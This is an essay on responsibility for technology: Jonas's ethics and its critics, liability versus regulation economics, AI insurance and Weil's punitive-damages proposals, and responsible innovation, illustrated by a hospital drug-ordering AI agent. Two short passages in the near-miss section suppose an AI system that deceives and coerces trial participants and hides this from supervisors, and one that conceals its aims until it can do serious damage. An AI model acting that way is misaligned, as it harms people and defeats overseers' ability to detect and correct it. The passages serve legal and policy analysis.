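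Jonas also distinguishes humanity's duty to exist from any individual's. In a passage that Chernilo quotes from the 1984 book, Jonas accepts that a person may in some circumstances have a right to commit suicide, but says humanity never does. If everyone alive freely agreed to have no more children, they would wrong no existing person, and no future person would be there to complain, but Jonas would still forbid it. He says the duty is to "the idea of Man" and not to future individuals, which is harder to grasp than a duty to leave one's grandchildren clean water.

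### Formal and substantive responsibility

Jonas distinguishes formal responsibility, for deeds already done, from substantive responsibility, which is forward-looking. Moser (2016) explains in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit* that, for Jonas, formal responsibility requires that the person actively caused the result and that the causal link be close enough to leave no doubt about who did it.

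A person has substantive responsibility for whatever depends on their power or is threatened by it. Jonas describes this responsibility as care for another being, when one recognises that care as a duty. If that being is in danger, the care becomes worry about what will happen to it if one does nothing.

Jonas separates substantive responsibility from keeping an agreement. Someone who breaks a contract has failed in a duty, but Jonas would not call them irresponsible for that alone, because the contract binds only because both sides agreed to it. Substantive responsibility comes from the worth of the thing someone is responsible for. A babysitter who leaves an hour early has broken an agreement with the parents. If this leaves a two-year-old alone in the house, the babysitter has also acted irresponsibly, and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned a finishing time.

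In a note to *The Concept of Responsibility* (1981), Jonas explains why the same word covers both senses. People with substantive responsibility can expect to bear formal responsibility later for what they did, or failed to do, in carrying it out. The babysitter looks after the child for the child's sake, but also knows that the parents will ask what happened. Jonas therefore does not treat the two senses as rivals.

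The connection holds for babysitters, ship's captains and the makers of hospital software. It is much weaker for distant generations, the case that concerns Jonas most. He says in the 1972 lecture that when the unborn are able to complain, "we, the culprits" will no longer be there. The damage will also have many causes spread over many decades, and formal responsibility requires a clear causal link. The threat of being called to account by future generations therefore adds little support to our duty to them. People alive now must enforce that duty on one another before the harm occurs.

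This is also where Jonas departs most clearly from Weber. Weber's politician answers for the foreseeable results of his actions, whereas Jonas wants people to take responsibility for dangers they cannot foresee in any detail. Weber leaves the choice of a cause to each politician's faith, but Jonas says that everyone must protect the survival of humanity, whatever else they believe. His imperative thus combines features of Weber's two ethics. People must study consequences to follow it, as in an ethic of responsibility, but they may not set it aside for better consequences of another kind, which is more like an ethic of conviction.

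### Power as the source of the duty

Moser argues that Jonas reversed the traditional idea of responsibility. For centuries, the weak had to justify themselves to the powerful. An Austrian basic law of 1867, for example, declared the emperor sacred, inviolable and answerable to no one. Jonas makes the powerful answer to whatever is fragile and depends on them, including animals and the rest of nature.

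Jonas also reverses Kant's claim that if people ought to do something, they must be able to do it. He thinks that people ought to control their power because they have it and are already using it, and that this duty grows as their power grows. In the invented case of the AI agent that orders drugs for hospitals, the developer might at first have little power over patients, because pharmacists still check every order. If hospitals then dismiss the staff who know how to order by hand, patients come to depend on the agent completely. On Jonas's view, the developer then owes them more care, even if its contracts have not changed.

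The most powerful actor in Jonas's account is humanity as a whole, which makes it hard to tell what any one person owes. Moser notes that individuals may feel increasingly powerless while humanity's collective power grows. Jonas thinks everyone who contributes to this collective power shares the responsibility, but he gives no method for dividing it.

The Catholic philosopher Robert Spaemann, whom Moser discusses, held that unlimited responsibility overburdens people and puts them in God's place. He preferred Thomas Aquinas's view that different people have different things to look after, and that none of them has to look after the whole universe because God does that. In Aquinas's example, a judge must condemn a criminal for the common good, while the criminal's wife rightly tries to save him for the sake of the family.

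Jonas answers, in Moser's account, that people can no longer rely on God or history to put things right. That explains why somebody must look after the whole, but not why everybody must. Since Jonas addresses his imperative to public policy, he could accept much of Spaemann's point. Governments could take on the duty and assign parts of it, so that a nurse giving an injection does not have to think about the survival of the species.

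### The parent and the statesman

Jonas illustrates substantive responsibility with two models, the older of which is the parent. As Theis explains, parents do not acquire their responsibility by agreement with the child, and they cannot resign from it. It covers everything the child needs, from food to education, and it is continuous because the child's life goes on. Jonas treats bringing a helpless being into existence as an implicit promise to keep it from perishing. Part of the parents' task is to raise a person who can take on responsibility in turn.

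A statesman chooses his responsibility. He seeks power over other people, but in Jonas's ideal he seeks it to use for their benefit. He acts through institutions on behalf of citizens who are mostly strangers to him, and the community he governs existed before he did. But like a parent's, his responsibility is comprehensive, continuous and directed towards the future.

The comparison does not extend to growing up. A child becomes an adult and the parents can let go, but Jonas denies that history has any such end point. He was arguing against Marxists who expected society to mature into a final, classless condition, and he chose his book's title as a reply to *The Principle of Hope* by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Since no statesman can know what society will eventually become, Jonas gives him the modest rule that he must do nothing to prevent people like himself from appearing in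 future, and must leave them able to act responsibly too.

Theis finds this account of politics so general that it is almost trivial. The criticism is fair for daily government, since the rule would not help a minister choose between a new hospital and a new railway. But the rule does exclude some policies, such as storing waste in a way that would require people to guard it for thousands of years.

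In both models the duty is one-sided. Parents do not feed a baby in exchange for something, and people in the distant future cannot do anything for those alive now. Theories that base duties on mutual benefit or contracts have difficulty explaining what anyone owes to future generations, because no bargain with them is possible. Jonas avoids this difficulty, though he does recognise a looser kind of reciprocity, since everyone who is responsible for others was once somebody else's responsibility.

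But if a duty has to be owed to someone, as in van de Poel's definition of forward-looking responsibility, it is not clear who is owed Jonas's duty. He accepts that people who do not exist have no right to come into existence, so he needs another basis for the duty to ensure that there will be people.

### Can nature create an obligation?

Jonas wrote that this duty was hard to justify, and perhaps impossible to justify without religion. In 1972 he told his audience that he was stuck on this problem. He said people had learned from science to see nature as matter without value, which undermined the basis of moral norms just when they were most needed. In the 1979 book he tried to restore that basis without appealing to faith, by arguing that nature contains value before any human judges it.

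Theis follows Jonas's argument step by step, starting with a hammer, which has a purpose only because its maker and user have one. A court of law also owes its purpose to people, but it cannot work unless its judges themselves aim at justice. Jonas then turns to living bodies. A walker uses his legs for purposes of his own. A cat stalking a mouse has no plan in mind, but its hunger drives it through the steps that lead to a meal. Jonas concludes that a purpose does not require conscious thought.

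Jonas next considers where purposes came from. Human beings evolved from simpler forms of life, and life arose from matter. He cannot believe that striving emerged from something that contained no trace of it, so he thinks nature as a whole must have had purposes, or something like them. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* defends this reasoning by arguing that people may infer from themselves what nature must be like, because they belong to nature and know from experience that their purposes affect what they do.

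The remaining steps lead from purposes to duty. Anything with a purpose can achieve it or fail, so some things are good for it and others bad. Jonas then claims that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and infinitely better than its absence. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist. When its existence depends on someone's power, that person ought to protect it.

Philosophers since David Hume have objected to arguments of this form because a statement about what ought to happen does not follow from statements about what does happen. A doctor who knows that a drug will save a patient still needs the premise that the patient should live before concluding that anyone ought to give the drug. Jonas replies that the objection assumes nature contains no value, which he disputes. This is fair, but he then has to establish that value independently, and his argument for it has gaps at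 several points.

Complex things often have properties that their parts lack. Water is wet, for example, but a single water molecule is not. Striving might likewise have first appeared with living cells. Theis accepts that organisms pursue purposes but sees no sense in attributing purposes to lifeless matter, and he notes that Jonas himself wavered on this.

Even if every organism has purposes, those purposes may be good only for the organism itself. The parasite that causes malaria strives to stay alive in a child's blood, and nobody concludes that people ought to help it. Jonas knows that living things survive by consuming others, and he says that nature must sometimes give way to the higher dignity of human beings. But he needs some further standard for that ranking, because the child and the parasite both have purposes.

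The decisive step in Jonas's argument is the claim that a world with purposes is better than one without. He argues that anyone who denied this would fall into a paradox, because the denial would itself pursue a purpose. But a committee can vote to dissolve itself without contradiction, and a pessimist's last purpose could be that all striving should end. Jonas treats the superiority of purpose as intuitively certain and calls it an axiom. In a footnote, he concedes that he is to some extent exploiting his readers' spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. Most readers do have that preference, but appealing to it does not prove that purpose is better.

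Jonas also argues more directly, from the example of a newborn baby, "whose mere breathing uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around". Anyone who looks at the baby knows somebody must take care of it. He thinks one such case is enough to refute the doctrine that facts never give rise to obligations. He admits that people can ignore the call, and that some societies have abandoned infants or sacrificed their firstborn, but he says this doesn't refute the baby's claim to care, just as deafness doesn't show that there is no sound.

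The example is persuasive, and almost nobody would ask for a further reason to feed the baby. A critic could still say that people see an obligation there because they already believe that children matter. The more serious problem is that the baby already exists and will die if nobody feeds it, whereas people who have not been conceived need nothing. The example therefore supports a duty to leave a habitable world to those who will be born, but not a duty to ensure that people are born.

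To cover that duty, Jonas argues that because only human beings can take responsibility, their first responsibility is to ensure that responsibility remains possible. This does not follow either. Someone who makes a promise must keep it, but nobody is obliged to make promises so that there will be some to keep. Theis concludes that Jonas postulates his theory of value and that it is a weak basis for an ethics. Jonas's detailed argument supports this conclusion, since it appeals to people already inclined to see humanity's continued existence as precious but would not convince anyone who seriously doubted it.

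### Doing without the foundation

Wolff (2009), in *Responsibility in an Era of Modern Technology and Nihilism, Part 1*, proposes to keep Jonas's ethics without its metaphysical foundation. He starts instead from a myth Jonas composed, in which God creates the world by giving up his power and leaving everything to chance and growth. When human beings appear, God can no longer intervene and watches anxiously, because the outcome of the divine adventure now depends on what they do.

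The myth expresses what is at stake for someone who refuses to believe that nothing matters. Wolff does not use it as a proof, but thinks it can serve Jonas's aim of overcoming nihilism. An advantage of this reading is that the ethics no longer fails if lifeless matter turns out to have no purposes. A convinced nihilist can reject the story, but this disadvantage seems small because the attempted proof would not have persuaded the nihilist either.

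In Part 2 of the article (2010), Wolff separates two meanings of responsibility that Jonas conflates. One is the openness to moral claims with which all ethics begins. The other is the basic rule that humanity and its capacity for responsible action must be preserved. People need that openness to care about a neighbour, a patient or a stranger. The rule applies to humanity as a whole and gives little help with ordinary choices.

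Wolff shows this with a case from Jonas's own book, in which a rescuer can save either a child or a valuable work of art from a burning house. Jonas saves the child, but he does not use his imperative to decide, since humanity would survive the loss of either. Wolff infers that the imperative has to work alongside other kinds of ethics. This limit is sensible, and it also applies to technology. If the hospital ordering agent fails and several patients suffer, the developer has wronged them, even though humanity's survival was never in doubt.

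### Who decides for the unborn?

Jonas leaves open who may decide what the future requires. Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher and one of the founders of discourse ethics, took up his theory in *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (1987). Discourse ethics holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open argument. Burckhart's *Ethik der Verantwortung* (2012) examines Jonas from Apel's standpoint and calls for an ethics that is reciprocal for all and must count the interests of everyone who takes part in life.

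The issue matters because protecting humanity's survival can harm some people. A government could protect the climate of the next century by closing the mines and farms that poor people depend on today. Chernilo asks what sacrifices Jonas would consider tolerable, especially from people who cannot lead a decent life now and might need to use up natural resources to do so, but Jonas's imperative contains no answer. An open debate would at least give the miners and farmers the chance to object and to propose that richer people bear the burden.

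Jonas could reply that the unborn cannot take part in any debate. For their interests to count, somebody living must speak for them and must already believe that they matter. A baby cannot argue its case either, yet its claim to be fed is as good as anyone's. This is a strong reply to the view that duties arise only from agreement, but it does not justify leaving out the people who can speak. Jonas gives a reason to include future people's interests in the discussion, and discourse ethics gives a reason why no single group should decide for them.

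Some of Jonas's political remarks suggest that he would have allowed a group to do so. In 1972 he observed that representative governments answer to present interests and that the unborn have no lobby. According to Theis, in the 1979 book Jonas called democracy at least temporarily unsuited to the hard policy of renunciation he expected, and reluctantly considered which form of "tyranny" might manage it better. Chernilo reads him as favouring a well-meaning technocracy, a government of experts, as the lesser evil, and adds that Jonas was wrongly impressed by the central planning of the socialist countries. In a 1992 magazine interview, Jonas still suspected that democracy in its present form, with its short horizon, was unsuitable in the long run.

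In other passages, however, Jonas criticised communism for its own faith in technology and for treating all of nature as raw material for human beings. He also wrote that a free system is morally preferable to an unfree one as long as it can protect itself from its own excesses, even if the unfree one would serve some important interests better. So he valued freedom but was prepared to suspend it in an emergency, and he did not say who would declare the emergency or end it.

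Chernilo's best argument is that Jonas wants future people to be able to govern themselves, so it is odd to take that ability away from people now. Another problem is that rulers who claimed to answer only to future generations would not answer to anyone who could question or remove them. In Jonas's own terms, they would have substantive responsibility without formal responsibility, and if they misjudged the danger, nobody could make them correct the mistake.

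### Those who can answer back, and those already harmed

The Hungarian philosopher Agnes Heller criticised Jonas's theory as abstract and asymmetric. Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo, who report her objection in a chapter on Jonas and vulnerability, reply that she underestimates how much modern technology has changed ethics. This answers part of her objection, because our relation to future people is asymmetric. We can ruin their world but they cannot affect ours, so an ethics based on equal exchange would miss the problem.

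But the asymmetry becomes a fault when someone applies the model of parent and infant to adults. Patients who depend on an AI ordering agent are vulnerable, yet they can ask questions, refuse a risk and complain. A developer that decided everything for their own good, as parents do for a baby, would fail to respect them. The criticism that Jonas's duty is abstract also holds. Modern technology may explain why people need a duty towards humanity as a whole, but that duty is too general to determine what a particular ministry or company should do.

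The German theologian Wolfgang Huber (2020), in *Ethics of responsibility in a theological perspective*, objects that Weber and Jonas look only to the future, whereas an adequate ethics must join past, present and future. He illustrates each with a parable from the Gospel of Matthew. For the past, servants have to account for what they did with the money their master gave them. For the present, the parable of the last judgement is about helping the person in need in front of you. For the future, the bridesmaids who bring enough oil for their lamps have prepared for an hour that nobody could predict.

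Huber overstates the case, since Weber's ethic is also retrospective and Jonas, in his 1981 note, expects those who take on a responsibility to be called to account for it later. Huber also describes fear as a selfish feeling, but Jonas recommends fearing for other people's descendants.

Even so, Huber has found a real gap. Jonas mentions formal responsibility mainly to set it aside, and he offers little to people already injured by a technology. Suppose a factory poisoned a river thirty years ago and has since installed the best filters available. Its owners now meet Jonas's imperative, and they never endangered humanity. The families downstream who fell ill may still want to know who allowed the poisoning and who will pay for their treatment.

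## The case for holding people to account after harm

The families who fell ill downstream of the factory want an explanation and money for treatment, and better filters give them neither. Claims like theirs can support a general policy of letting people try new technology without asking permission and making them answer for any damage. Defenders say this policy compensates victims, shows everyone what is dangerous, and leaves people free to experiment. It also makes them careful beforehand, because they know they may have to pay.

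Compensation is first of all a matter of fairness. *The Domain of Torts*, an article on American accident law, argues that courts already take a strict view of people who endanger others purely for private gain. If they face no danger from those others in return, they must pay for the harm they cause, however large their gain. A quarry owner whose blasting sends a rock through a neighbour's roof must pay for the damage even if the stone was worth more than the house. Safety rules do not provide compensation. If a regulator approved the AI agent that orders a hospital's drugs, and the agent then caused a shortage, the approval would not pay for the care of injured patients.

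### Learning from what goes wrong

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that people usually become safer by making mistakes and recovering from them. He called this strategy resilience and contrasted it with anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent harm. The sociologist James F. Short (1990) sets out the book's premises in his review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. Nobody can be certain what a new thing will do. The same objects bring both safety and danger, as when a drug cures most patients and poisons a few. A system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, a town would have worse food if the government rescued every failing restaurant.

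Wildavsky opposed "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they can show it will do no harm. He thought it deprived people of the benefits of whatever they did not try, and could even make them less safe. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with one they know much less about.

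People can learn from harm what they could not forecast. The ordering agent's developer cannot test every combination of orders, but the first late deliveries may reveal one that causes trouble, and other hospitals can then watch for it. This only works if someone finds out why the deliveries were late. A developer that can quietly settle with one hospital has little reason to tell the rest, so learning from error depends on making people explain what happened.

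Jonas treated ignorance as a reason for restraint, whereas Wildavsky thought people should try unknown things in small doses so that they learn to cope with surprises. He preferred anticipation only where people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. But Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had earlier accepted, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, that a society in which the slightest error could lead to catastrophe would have to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from. Wildavsky's two positions conflict when a danger is both poorly understood and impossible to recover from, the case that worried Jonas.

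Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and pays little attention to who gets which. People hurt by someone else's experiment may not care that the average person gained. Short also questions Wildavsky's inference that, because society keeps getting safer, new things must do more good than harm. Many hazards were old ones that had only recently been discovered, and people became safer partly because governments monitored public health without knowing what they would find.

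Making innovators pay for their errors would answer much of the complaint about fairness, but Wildavsky disliked strict liability, the strongest form of this remedy. He approved of the older American law, which made people pay only if they were at fault. In his view, courts that abandoned this rule for strict liability had turned accident law into another kind of regulation. Towns spent money on insurance that they could have spent on safety, and doctors ordered needless tests to guard against lawsuits. Short replies that the older law was responsible for much of the callousness of the nineteenth century. He adds that accident law has neither deterred companies from causing injuries that appear only years later nor reliably compensated the victims.

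### Blaming people to change what they do next

Several philosophers have justified blame by its effect on future conduct, although it cannot undo an injury. The philosopher Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, argued in *Problems of Ethics* (1930) that punishment is a way of giving people motives. On his account, the person responsible for an act is the one whose motives must be changed to prevent another like it. A thief's great-grandparents are among the causes of the theft, but nobody punishes them, because doing so would have no effect. Schlick excused people with severe mental illness because the threat of punishment would not influence them.

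J.J.C. Smart took the same approach in 1961, using the example of a schoolboy who has not done his homework. Scolding the boy may help if he was lazy, but it will not help if he found the work too hard. This theory explains why ignorance and compulsion are excuses. Blaming a developer that skipped an obvious test may lead it and its competitors to run the test next time, but blame would not have revealed a fault that nobody could have found.

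The theory has trouble when someone deserves blame but blaming them would do no good, or the reverse. Suppose the engineer who skipped the test has retired and nobody else will hear about the case. Blaming her would improve nothing, yet the injured patients may rightly think she deserves it. Conversely, publicly disgracing an innocent engineer might frighten the whole industry into being more careful.

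Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), responds by justifying the practice of blame as a whole. He thinks people should keep the practice because it helps them get better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. Within the practice, they judge each person by what that person did. Similarly, football's rules exist to make a good game, but a referee awards a goal because the ball crossed the line, even if the game would be more exciting without it. On this view, people may blame the retired engineer but not the innocent one. People who expected blame whatever they did would also have no reason to behave better.

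Vargas's version is the most plausible of the three, and it gives a society a good reason to investigate accidents and say who was at fault. But it makes the patients' claim depend on the benefits of holding people to account. Most people would think the developer owed the patients an explanation and compensation even if nobody learned anything from the case. Accountability is therefore justified both by its effect on future behaviour and, even where it has no such effect, by what victims are owed.

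### The prospect of paying

Economists have worked out how far the threat of paying makes people careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the theory, much of which Shavell developed. Suppose a firm spends *x* on precautions, and an accident that does harm *h* then has probability *p(x)*, which falls as the firm spends more. Society does best when the total of precautions and expected harm, *x* + *p(x)h*, is as small as possible. If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, its own expected costs are also *x* + *p(x)h*, so it will choose the level of care that is best for society. The court only has to measure the harm, without knowing which precautions exist or what they cost.

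For example, suppose a precaution costs 3 million and reduces the chance of a 100 million harm from 10% to 5%. Expected harm falls from 10 million to 5 million, so the precaution saves 2 million more than it costs. A firm that would have to pay the whole 100 million would take the precaution even if no regulator required it.

If the firm has only 40 million to lose, an accident would bankrupt it and the victims would bear the other 60 million. The precaution still costs 3 million but reduces the firm's own expected loss by only 2 million, from 4 million to 2 million, so the firm does without it. Under these assumptions, the precaution pays only for a firm with more than 60 million to lose.

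Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but cannot make it pay in full. Shavell notes that a firm can no longer lose in court the money it has spent on care, but this makes little difference here. The firm would spend 3 million on care and then have a 5% chance of losing the remaining 37 million, for a total expected cost of 4.85 million. That is still more than the 4 million it expects to lose if it does nothing.

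A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the court requires, can work better for such a firm. If the court requires this precaution, the firm can spend 3 million and owe nothing after an accident, or skip it and face an expected loss of 4 million. It would then take the precaution, even with only 31 million to lose. But the court must know that the precaution exists and was worth taking, which may be too much to expect with a new technology.

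### Four reasons to prefer liability or regulation

Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that four factors determine whether a society should rely on liability or on safety rules.

- Knowledge of the risk: if firms know more than the government about the dangers of their work and how to reduce them, liability has the advantage because it lets them choose the precautions. If the government knows more, it can do better by prescribing them.
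- Ability to pay: the less an injurer can pay compared with the harm, the weaker the threat of liability and the stronger the case for rules.
- Likelihood of a suit: liability also loses force if victims do not know who hurt them, or find it too expensive to go to court.
- Administrative cost: a regulator has to check firms whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts deal only with cases in which someone was hurt.

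The last point applies even if courts and regulators demand the same standard of conduct. If 1,000 firms use a machine and ten have accidents, a regulator may have to inspect all 1,000, but a court examines only the ten. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, concludes that courts can therefore examine each firm's behaviour in more detail.

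Shavell thinks these factors roughly explain why societies leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability but regulate major dangers to health and the environment, where the harm may exceed a firm's assets or be hard to trace. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) separately finds that it is generally best to use both. A regulator that knows too little will set some rules badly, and firms that might escape paying will take too little care, so each method partly makes up for the other's weakness.

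The developer of the ordering agent probably knows more about its faults than any regulator does, which favours liability. A hospital that runs out of a drug will also notice, and it has lawyers who can bring a claim. But if thousands of hospitals bought the same agent and it failed in all of them at once, the developer could not pay for the harm.

### Where the threat does not work

A firm that has already lost everything has no financial reason to prevent further harm. A firm with assets of 40 million has as much to lose from a 100 million accident as from one a thousand times larger. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, so it would have no further financial reason to prevent the system from killing two million.

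Other harms leave no trace of who caused them. People may breathe a chemical for years without knowing it and then develop a cancer that has several possible causes. Courts traditionally make a defendant pay only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If ten factories each emitted a tenth of the chemical, none meets that test, so none has to pay. Some courts have made each firm pay in proportion to the probability that it was the cause, so each factory would pay a tenth of the damages. Another remedy is to raise the damages. Shavell shows that if polluters are caught only one time in four, making them pay four times the harm restores their incentive to be careful. Neither method works if the victims never discover that anyone has hurt them.

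Finally, some harms would leave nobody able to sue. Weil points out that no one could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe could still destroy the courts. The unborn generations Jonas was concerned about cannot sue either. Even some harms to people now alive give no particular person a legal claim, as when false stories spread by AI influence an election.

### Making firms insure themselves

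The usual remedy for firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause is compulsory insurance. In the example, full cover would cost the firm about 10 million without the precaution and 5 million with it, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. The firm would take the precaution, because spending 3 million on it would save 5 million on the premium. But it would not buy full cover voluntarily, because it expects to lose only 4 million if it is uninsured.

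This depends on whether the insurer can see if the firm took the precaution. If the insurer cannot, it must charge careful and careless firms the same premium. The firm then has even less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Shavell says that in such cases the government might do better to ban liability insurance than to require it.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines which of these effects is likely to be stronger. Studies of environmental damage have found that firms with too little to lose take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help. Car insurers also funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes, which millions of drivers could hardly have organised themselves. But insurers have also set prices too low to win customers, and have helped policyholders hide information that might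 be used against them in court.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, recommends a narrow requirement that AI developers insure against catastrophes. Ideally, a single specialised insurer owned by the developers would cover them all. They would then have a reason to watch one another, since they would all pay for one member's disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers a similar insurer, along with bonds that would pass part of the risk to investors and a rule making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer could not. These arrangements would increase the money available to victims, but a large enough catastrophe would still exhaust it.

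Insurance cannot replace liability. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably will not work without liability. A firm that would not have to compensate its victims has no liability to insure against, and any premium it did pay would not reflect the harm it might do to them.

Compulsory insurance also takes away some of the freedom that made accountability after harm attractive. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that developers be required to carry more cover as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither get insurance for its system nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to release it. Weil admits that this is partly regulation in advance. The insurer would in effect decide whether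 the system could be released, though unlike a government official it would lose money if it misjudged the danger.

### Paying without fault

Strict liability addresses a different weakness, that a firm can meet every accepted standard and still cause harm. Weil observes that when a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released the system at all. He would therefore apply to AI the rule for dynamite and pet tigers, which makes owners pay for the injuries these cause even if the owners were careful.

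In the earlier example, the firm still causes 5 million of expected harm after taking its precaution. Suppose its product earns 6 million before the cost of the precaution. Under a negligence rule, the firm spends 3 million on care, owes nothing for accidents, and keeps 3 million. But the expected harm leaves society 2 million worse off than if the firm had never sold the product. Strict liability would make the firm bear that loss, and it would stop selling the product or look for a better precaution.

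In 2025 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that it was too early to rely on existing accident law because norms for AI were still forming, and that differing state rules would burden smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) replied that blocking the states from acting would leave a vacuum. Frazier's concern about unsettled norms is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability, because a court needs a standard of care to find negligence but only has to establish cause and harm to impose strict liability.

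Others object to strict liability because of its effect on insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it could greatly raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Buyers would pay this cost if developers raised their prices to cover it. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case whether to impose strict liability, based on what risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it, and who can insure it. He would not impose it for an AI financial adviser, because all its clients lose money at once when a market crashes, and neither the adviser nor an insurer can prevent or spread the loss. Logue's approach is sensible for ordinary products, but if nobody will insure against a possible catastrophe, that may be a reason for the developer not to take the risk.

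### Making firms pay for near misses

Nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award them earlier, after smaller harms. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation for victims' losses, to reflect the larger risk.

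He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough willing participants, it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the hundred people harmed, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

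That is 200 times the ordinary compensation, and American courts have been reluctant to approve such high multiples. They also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He prefers legislation, because developers must know in advance what they may have to pay.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen is harder. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be. A jury would make its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulation, but a jury may still learn very little from a failure in one drug trial about whether the true chance was 0.2% or 0.002%. In the example, the smaller figure would reduce the punitive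 damages from $2 billion to $20 million.

The proposal also requires enough near misses. The award of $2 billion is correct only if every release of such a system leads to a lawsuit of this kind. If only one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect, and many developers could not pay it. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they would probably not be enough to prevent the most extreme risks.

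Developers might also learn to prevent the small, visible failures without reducing the large risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this and says that punitive damages for a small harm should depend heavily on how much preventing it would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But as he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, a developer that eliminated the small harms would owe no punitive damages, whatever risk remained. This would happen if a system hid its aims until it could do serious damage.

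Scholars disagree about whether larger punitive damages would leave society better off. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts Weil's call for them with proposals to limit or bar such damages. Insurers can price a loss with a known ceiling much more easily than a jury's estimate of a disaster that never occurred. Shavell discusses another way to charge for risk, a tax equal to the expected harm, which would not depend on a near miss occurring. A firm with $100,000 that has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage could not pay for the accident, but it could pay a tax of $10,000. Weil rejects such a tax for AI because officials cannot tell how much each of a developer's decisions adds to the risk, whereas they can for a ton of carbon dioxide. They would also have to set the tax before the system had failed, when they knew least about it. He accepts that governments may have to approve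 AI systems before release, as they do with drugs, if near misses turn out to be rare.

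## Responsible innovation: steering a technology while it is being developed

Neither approval before release nor payment after harm covers the years in which engineers and managers decide what to build. Supporters of responsible innovation think those years matter most. They want developers to examine a technology's aims and effects while they are still working on it, and to change their plans when they find something wrong. On this view, responsibility is a continuing activity that a court's verdict or a regulator's permission cannot replace.

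### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why steering is difficult. Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once they can see the harms, in a phrase that Genus and Stirling quote, "control has become costly and slow". His example is the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a political reason for the later difficulty: groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and obstruct control.

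The AI agent that orders drugs for hospitals could follow the same course. While a single ward is trying it out, the pharmacist can go back to ordering by hand the next morning. Ten years later, the hospital may have nobody who knows how to order by hand, and the wholesalers may accept only automated orders.

Collingridge also proposed ways around the dilemma, though later writers often cite it without them. Since he did not expect better forecasts, he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes would come to light quickly, before a large investment had been made, and would be inexpensive to correct. Many small units are easier to change than a few huge ones, although they give up some economies of scale. His cautionary cases included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, all of which took years to build and depended on specialised infrastructure.

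Like Wildavsky, Collingridge wanted people to learn by trial and error. But he thought they should avoid any decision they could not take in small steps, and he wanted the interest groups involved to share power, each with a veto. The veto would protect people who might otherwise suffer from someone else's experiment, but it would also let one group block a tool that could save lives. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected.

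### Four parts, applied to a hospital

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework for responsible innovation with four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. Each would change how a company developed the ordering agent.

Anticipation means exploring what could happen, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict what will. The developer might imagine the agents at 200 hospitals noticing the same shortage on the same morning and all ordering the same substitute. A test on one hospital's past orders would not reveal that problem, but a developer who had thought of it could limit how much each agent may order in a day.

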